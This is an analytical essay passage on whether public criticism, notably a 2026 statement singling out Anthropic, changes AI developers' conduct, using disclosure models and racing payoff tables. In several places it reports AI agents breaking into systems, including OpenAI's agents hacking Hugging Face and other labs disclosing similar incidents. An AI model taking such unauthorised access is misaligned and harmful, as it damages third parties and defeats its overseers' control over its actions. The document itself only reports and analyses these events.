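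The MisAnthropic Statement condemned Anthropic and mentioned its rivals only in passing, yet OpenAI took comparable steps over the same months and published its figures first. This suggests both companies were responding to something they had in common, such as the July incidents, Coxon's criticism of both or the risk of new laws. However, OpenAI may also have worried about being named next, so its conduct does not prove that the statement had no effect.

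### Checkable conduct and racing

The table compares the main cases. It counts a harm as a company's own if the company could have stopped causing it without help from competitors.

| Charge | Own or collective | What the company did next | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-recognition software fails darker-skinned women (2018) | Own | All three named vendors cut their errors within months | Better versions may have been on the way |
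| OpenAI silences departing staff (2024) | Own | Released most of them within a week | Legal risk, anger among staff |
| Anthropic missed a promised safety step (2025) | Own | Called the promise outdated | None needed, since little changed |
| Google published a safety report late (2025) | Own | Published later reports on time | European rules, earlier press coverage |
| Four developers weakened their promises to pause (2026) | Own, under pressure from rivals | None restored its promise | None needed |
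| Google had not disclosed its model's break-ins (2026) | Own | Disclosed them after a reporter's inquiry | Rivals had already disclosed theirs |
| Anthropic's draft bill overrides too much state law (2026) | Own | Promised changes, then favoured a federal floor | A coming change of power in Congress |
| Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to superintelligence (Coxon, 2026) | Collective | Promised access for outside evaluators; called for a slower pace | July incidents, earlier plans, share sales |
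| Anthropic is racing and is not a safe AI company (the MisAnthropic Statement, 2026) | Mostly collective | Delayed training and paused releases | July incidents, METR's findings, possible regulation, earlier decisions |

Criticism of specific conduct has the better record. In five of the seven cases about a company's own conduct, the company moved at least partway towards what its critics wanted, and the critics probably deserve much of the credit in the first two. Larger changes followed the two campaigns against racing, but nobody can say with any confidence that the campaigns caused them.

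This difference may depend less on whether outsiders can check the conduct than on how much the change would burden the company. The successful demands were easy to meet, since a company with billions of dollars can retrain a face classifier or publish a document on time. Both failures involved public promises that would have restricted what a company did next. Developers may therefore respond to criticism mainly when doing so doesn't slow them down. Critics of racing are asking for the change that would burden developers most.

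The list is also biased towards successful criticism, because journalists write about companies that change their minds, while complaints that everyone ignored leave little record. There may be many more failures like the one over Anthropic's old promise.

### Evidence that could separate cause from coincidence

Dated internal records would help most in determining whether the statement of 18 November caused the delay. If Anthropic's computing schedule shows that by October the company had already moved the start of pretraining to January, the statement was not the cause. If the schedule changed on 20 November, critics would have a much stronger claim. The embedded evaluators may be able to see such records, and the company could let them publish the date of the change without revealing anything useful to a competitor. Former employees or a lawsuit may eventually reveal the same information.

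Anthropic's behaviour over the next few months will also help show whether the delay is really about security. Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. If security is the reason, training should start when the new systems are ready, whether or not anyone is still criticising the company. If public attention moves on and Anthropic starts on time with the work unfinished, the delay was probably at least partly for show. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the company says in advance what it has to finish.

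A delayed release is weaker evidence that public criticism works if the company has delayed releases without it before than if the company has never delayed one. Amodei held back the first version of Claude in 2022, when few people had heard of Anthropic, and probably gave up billions of dollars by doing so, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. He also held back Mythos for months in early 2026. A company with that history might well have delayed another model without any public pressure.

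Critics could also test the effect of publicity with an experiment. The AI Safety Index rates nine companies on 37 points, which makes 333 judgments. For each company, the Future of Life Institute could choose half of the weak points at random, publicise those in press releases, and leave the rest in the appendix. If companies improved more on the publicised points than on the others by the next edition, the publicity would be the likely reason, since a new law or an accident would affect both halves about equally. This method could work for things like whistleblower policies and late reports, but not for the speed of the race, because the developers are all in the same race and there is no other to compare it with.

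## Whether to single out the company that claims to be safest

*The MisAnthropic Statement* may target the wrong company even if every charge in it is true. Rivals watch how the public treats the company that talks most about safety, and may decide from that whether to talk about safety too.

### The case for singling out Anthropic

People can fairly criticise a company for breaking a safety promise without checking whether its competitors, which made no such promise, behave any better. Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, made a criticism of this kind. According to The National, he said that Anthropic's leaders warn in public that self-improving AI could cause human extinction within a decade, while "boasting to prospective investors" that it is their competitive advantage. Anthropic asked people to judge it by a higher standard, so investors and recruits who believed it have a special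 reason to object. But its claims don't make it more responsible than its competitors for harms they produce together, so they justify extra attention to its branding and pledges more than to its part in the race.

Anthropic also benefits from its reputation. Exame calls it the company's most valuable asset, and Axios suggested in July that the caution that had isolated Anthropic had also helped it succeed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation led the campaign, worries about the reputation's effect on Anthropic's own judgment. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him on the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

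The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that Anthropic still has a "halo effect" among people who work on AI safety. It says that safety organisations have criticised the company relatively little, partly because its leaders built most of the field and are "roughly its sole funder". The funding claim is overstated, since groups such as the Future of Life Institute have had other large donors. But if the people best able to judge Anthropic have been too lenient, a letter about Anthropic alone may correct an imbalance. It would also be unfair to judge the letter without considering criticism of OpenAI, which California's attorney general sued over the break-in at Hugging Face two days before the letter appeared, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

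Critics can also argue that Anthropic makes the whole AI race look respectable. If the company that worries most about AI keeps building it, an engineer at Google can tell herself that she can share those worries and build it too. This reasoning probably influences some thoughtful people, but Meta and xAI have never seemed to rely on Anthropic's example to justify building AI.

Finally, Anthropic may be the company most likely to listen. When critics attacked its draft bill, its head of federal affairs identified four main criticisms and answered them publicly, though thezvi found the answers inadequate. A campaigner with limited time has good reason to start with a company that answers, but if all campaigners did this, a company could escape criticism by ignoring it.

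In *Anthropic delenda est*, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US and signed the statement, gives another reason to include Anthropic. She argues that if campaigners attacked only xAI, OpenAI and DeepMind and brought them down, Anthropic would remain. This is a good reason to criticise Anthropic along with the others, as her hashtag #YesALLAICompanies suggests, but not to criticise it alone.

### The case against

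The statement's opening charge uses Anthropic's own warnings as evidence against it. A company that had never mentioned the danger might be negligent, but it could not be accused of contradicting itself, so other companies could conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

Anthropic's candour about risk may already have harmed it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. According to The Next Web, it called the order disproportionate and said that other companies' models, including OpenAI's, had the same capability. Critics said Anthropic's warnings had helped bring about the order. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026)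 reports a Financial Times count in which 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman.

Anthropic talked about the subject more by those numbers, but a company can use such words to lobby as well as to confess. The government might also have acted because Anthropic had just released a very powerful model. Still, if officials did respond to the warnings, Anthropic lost customers for saying something that was also true of its competitors.

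A second objection is that selective criticism spares worse offenders. The AI Safety Index grades xAI well below Anthropic, yet the statement names only Anthropic. Dossier, a newsletter hostile to both sides, asked why "doomers" would attack the most "doomery" company in the industry. It answered that Anthropic and its accusers are rival factions that both want to take control of AI away from ordinary people. This explanation fits the signatories who want governments to ban superintelligence, but not the open-source advocates on the list, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, who want more people to have the technology.

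Selective criticism may also discourage companies from making public promises. Anthropic was criticized for withdrawing a public promise to pause, while companies that never made such a promise avoided that criticism. The next developer to consider one may reasonably decide to state a nonbinding goal instead.

### When scrutiny makes a company say less

In *Greenwash*, the economists Lyon and Maxwell (2011) modelled mathematically how criticism can silence a company. They define greenwash as publicising good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad. They began with a puzzle from the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, where activists gave BP a mock award for advertising its renewable energy without mentioning its search for more oil. Exxon, one of the loudest sceptics about climate change, attracted less attention.

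In the model, a company has two projects. Each succeeds with probability r, which investors know. A success adds u to the company's value and a failure adds a smaller amount, d. Before reporting, the manager learns each result with probability θ. He can withhold a result but cannot lie about it, and investors value the company based on what he reports and what they think he might be hiding.

An activist investigates if a company reports success on one project and nothing about its other project. If she finds a hidden failure, she runs a campaign that costs the company P. Her chance of catching and punishing greenwash is α, so its expected cost to the company is αP. She does not punish failure itself or silence.

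Suppose the manager knows of one success and one failure. Without the activist, he reports only the success. If αP is at least u − d, the most he could gain from greenwash, he instead reports both results, or neither if r is greater than 1/(2 − θ).

For example, suppose a success is worth 10 and a failure 0, the manager has an even chance of knowing each result, and the expected penalty is 10. The table applies Lyon and Maxwell's formulas to two companies, one that investors expect to succeed 80% of the time and one that they expect to succeed 30% of the time. It shows what each company is worth after each kind of report.

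| What the manager reports | Company expected to succeed 80% of the time | Company expected to succeed 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the success, with no penalty | 16.7 | 11.8 |
| Only the success, with the penalty | 8 | 3 |
| Both results | 10 | 10 |
| Neither result | 12.7 | 3.5 |

The penalty stops both companies from misleading people, but it leads one to disclose more and the other less. The company with a poor reputation admits its failure so that it can also report its success, which it badly needs investors to know about. The company with a good reputation goes silent, because investors already expect it to succeed and will mostly assume that it has not learned its results yet. Lyon and Maxwell therefore advise activists who want more disclosure to favor companies with poor prospects as targets over well-regarded ones that don't fully know their own impact.

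Lyon and Maxwell also suggest a remedy, which is for companies to adopt internal systems for tracking pollution. If everyone knows that a company measures its results well, they will take its silence as a sign of bad results. In the example, raising the manager's chance of knowing each result from 50% to 90% cuts the value of silence for the well-regarded company from 12.7 to about 5.7, so it reports both results. In their model a company has no reason to adopt a tracking system voluntarily, because it makes hiding failures harder, so they think public policy may have to encourage it. Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company could serve a similar purpose if the public knows what they have measured.

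Other research on scrutiny is more encouraging. In *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, Marquis and Toffel (2012) asked what deters companies from reporting only their less harmful effects on the environment. A later version, published with Yanhua Zhou in 2016, covered 4,750 companies in 45 countries. It found that the more environmentally damaging companies were less likely to report selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny. This is consistent with the model, in which pressure makes companies with poor records more open, but it is less reassuring about companies with good reputations.

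### Whether AI companies have gone quiet

Anthropic resembles a company that the model predicts will say less. It has a good reputation to lose, and Amodei admits that it understands very little of what happens inside its models. But so far it has mostly disclosed more. In February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, it also began publishing regular reports on its models' risks. It kept warning the public after the June order and replied to its critics at length in the autumn.

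The companies' behaviour after the July break-in resembles a case that Lyon and Maxwell discuss. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Exxon had to tell its shareholders about the spill, but other large oil companies also started writing more about the environment in their annual reports. OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own, as did Google after a journalist's inquiry. In November OpenAI published its pretraining results and called on others to do the same, as thezvi noted.

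Anthropic's cuts to METR's report and xAI's failure to answer the latest AI Safety Index survey are signs of withdrawal, but neither is a good test of the model. Anthropic said it feared helping its rivals go faster, which would have been a reason to make the cuts even without critics. As for xAI, a company with little good news has nothing to gain from reporting, whether or not an activist is watching.

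The worry that criticism makes companies promise less has more support, since Anthropic and other leading developers have weakened their promises to pause. Criticism may have contributed, along with competition, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Lyon and Maxwell modelled reports about the past, so their model doesn't show how criticism affects promises about the future.

A growing company also has reasons to exaggerate its virtues. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* describes later research by Lyon on companies that understate their environmental progress. Growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to overstate their progress. Lyon concludes that what companies say depends on "who's watching them most closely". Anthropic needed money from investors and goodwill from regulators in 2026, so it had strong reasons to keep advertising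 its safety work whatever its critics said.

### Criticising one company or both

The earlier example of two developers, A and B, shows how selective criticism could backfire. Each got 4 points if both paced and 2 if both raced, while a lone racer got 5 and a lone pacer got 1. A developer always got exactly one point more by racing than by pacing. Both would therefore pace if any company that raced lost more than one point in staff, customers and goodwill because of criticism, just as they would if racing brought a fine of that size.

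If critics target only A, a careful company like the one Anthropic claims to be, A slows down. B keeps racing because it gets 5 points for racing and only 4 for slowing down too. A's score falls from 2 to 1, while B's rises from 2 to 5. The critics wanted to slow the race, but their pressure on A has given B the lead.

Singling out the company that claims to be safest could make everyone less safe. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 6% if that company, A, leads and 10% if its rival, B, does. In an even race each leads half the time, so the risk is 8%. If criticism slows A so that B leads, and B behaves as before, the risk rises to 10%. Criticising A alone lowers the risk only if the slower race makes B careful enough to bring its own risk below 8%.

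If company A withdrew, company B might be more careful, since a bigger lead makes a team more careful in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But B would gain little time if a third company were close behind.

The answer also depends on how much safer A is. If both companies carried a 10% risk, the even race would also carry a 10% risk, and anything that made B more careful would help. Someone who thinks Anthropic is barely safer than OpenAI has much less reason than Amodei to fear slowing Anthropic alone. If A were very likely to win the race, B would have to improve more to make up for taking A's place.

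The calculation changes again if the companies sincerely want to slow down together. In that assurance game, racing alone is worth only 3 points, so B will pace once it can see that A has slowed, and criticising one company is enough to slow both. If the risk is 4% when both pace and stays at 10% when B races alone, criticising only A reduces the risk as long as the chance that B follows is more than one in three. Campaigners who single out Anthropic are in effect relying on its rivals to be sincere about wanting to slow down.

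All of these figures are invented, and they assume that criticism is strong enough to change a company's choice. The MisAnthropic Statement did not visibly reduce Anthropic's share price. If it was too weak to slow Anthropic, it was also too weak to put OpenAI ahead. Its effect on staff might matter more. Researchers who leave Anthropic strengthen a rival if they join OpenAI, but not if they join an independent evaluator.

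### Other ways to criticise

Critics can distribute blame and praise in other ways. The table shows how several of these affect the two companies if criticism subtracts 2 points, credit adds 2, and racing alone is again worth 5.

| What critics do | What the companies do | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise any company that races | Both pace | 4, 4 |
| Criticise only A for racing | A paces, B races | 1, 5 |
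| Credit only A for pacing | A paces, B races | 3, 5 |
| Criticise a company only if it races while the other paces | Both pace or both race, depending on trust | 4, 4 or 2, 2 |

*Grading every company on one scale* comes closest to criticising any company that races. The AI Safety Index does this for safety practices. A common scale also protects companies from unfair accusations. In 2025, when critics said Anthropic's models were uniquely politically biased, Anthropic cited a conservative think tank's study that had found its main model less biased than most competitors' models. Anthropic could not cite a similar comparison to answer the charge that it accelerates AI research more than anyone else, because nobody has measured the other companies as METR measured Anthropic. Such a comparison may become possible, since OpenAI announced in November that it was bringing in researchers from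 METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, according to TheWrap.

Critics could name each company for its own conduct, blaming OpenAI for Hugging Face, Anthropic for its abandoned promise and xAI for its missing safety reports. No company could then complain that it was being blamed for the others' faults. Such criticism can also influence companies it doesn't name. According to a summary of the forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic abandoned the gag clauses in its severance agreements only after the public had criticised OpenAI for similar ones. But this approach doesn't address the speed of the race itself, which may be dangerous even if every company keeps its promises.

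*Crediting costly steps* answers the worry that critics punish the most careful company. In the table, praise slows A just as blame does but leaves it with 3 points instead of 1, so A keeps more of its staff and influence. B still races unless it can earn the same credit. The public sometimes gives such credit unprompted. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands in early 2026, its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

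Praise works badly when it is vague or partisan. In 2025 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and criticised other developers for disregarding safety. 404 Media reports that David Sacks promptly used the endorsement against Anthropic. Critics would do better to praise a particular decision, such as holding back Mythos, and to say what the company gave up by making it. Praising Anthropic's character may encourage the self-assurance that worries Hendrycks.

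*Making criticism depend on what rivals do* would take companies at their word when they say they cannot slow down alone. Critics could ask every developer whether it would accept a common limit, with inspections, if the others did. They would then criticise those that refused, and those that kept racing after the rest had slowed. This is the fairest approach to a company that really cannot slow down alone, but it gives nobody a reason to go first. It would also let a company blame its rivals indefinitely, even if it could easily have taken more care on its own, so critics would still have to object to failures such as skipped tests.

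Companies can respond to one another only if they know what the others are doing. On the day of the statement, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic was developing AI safely. He replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," and said it was bad to race while knowing so little about each other's work, according to TheWrap. Four days later OpenAI published its pretraining results. Critics could now ask every other frontier developer for the same figures or a better measure of its progress, and criticise any that provides neither.
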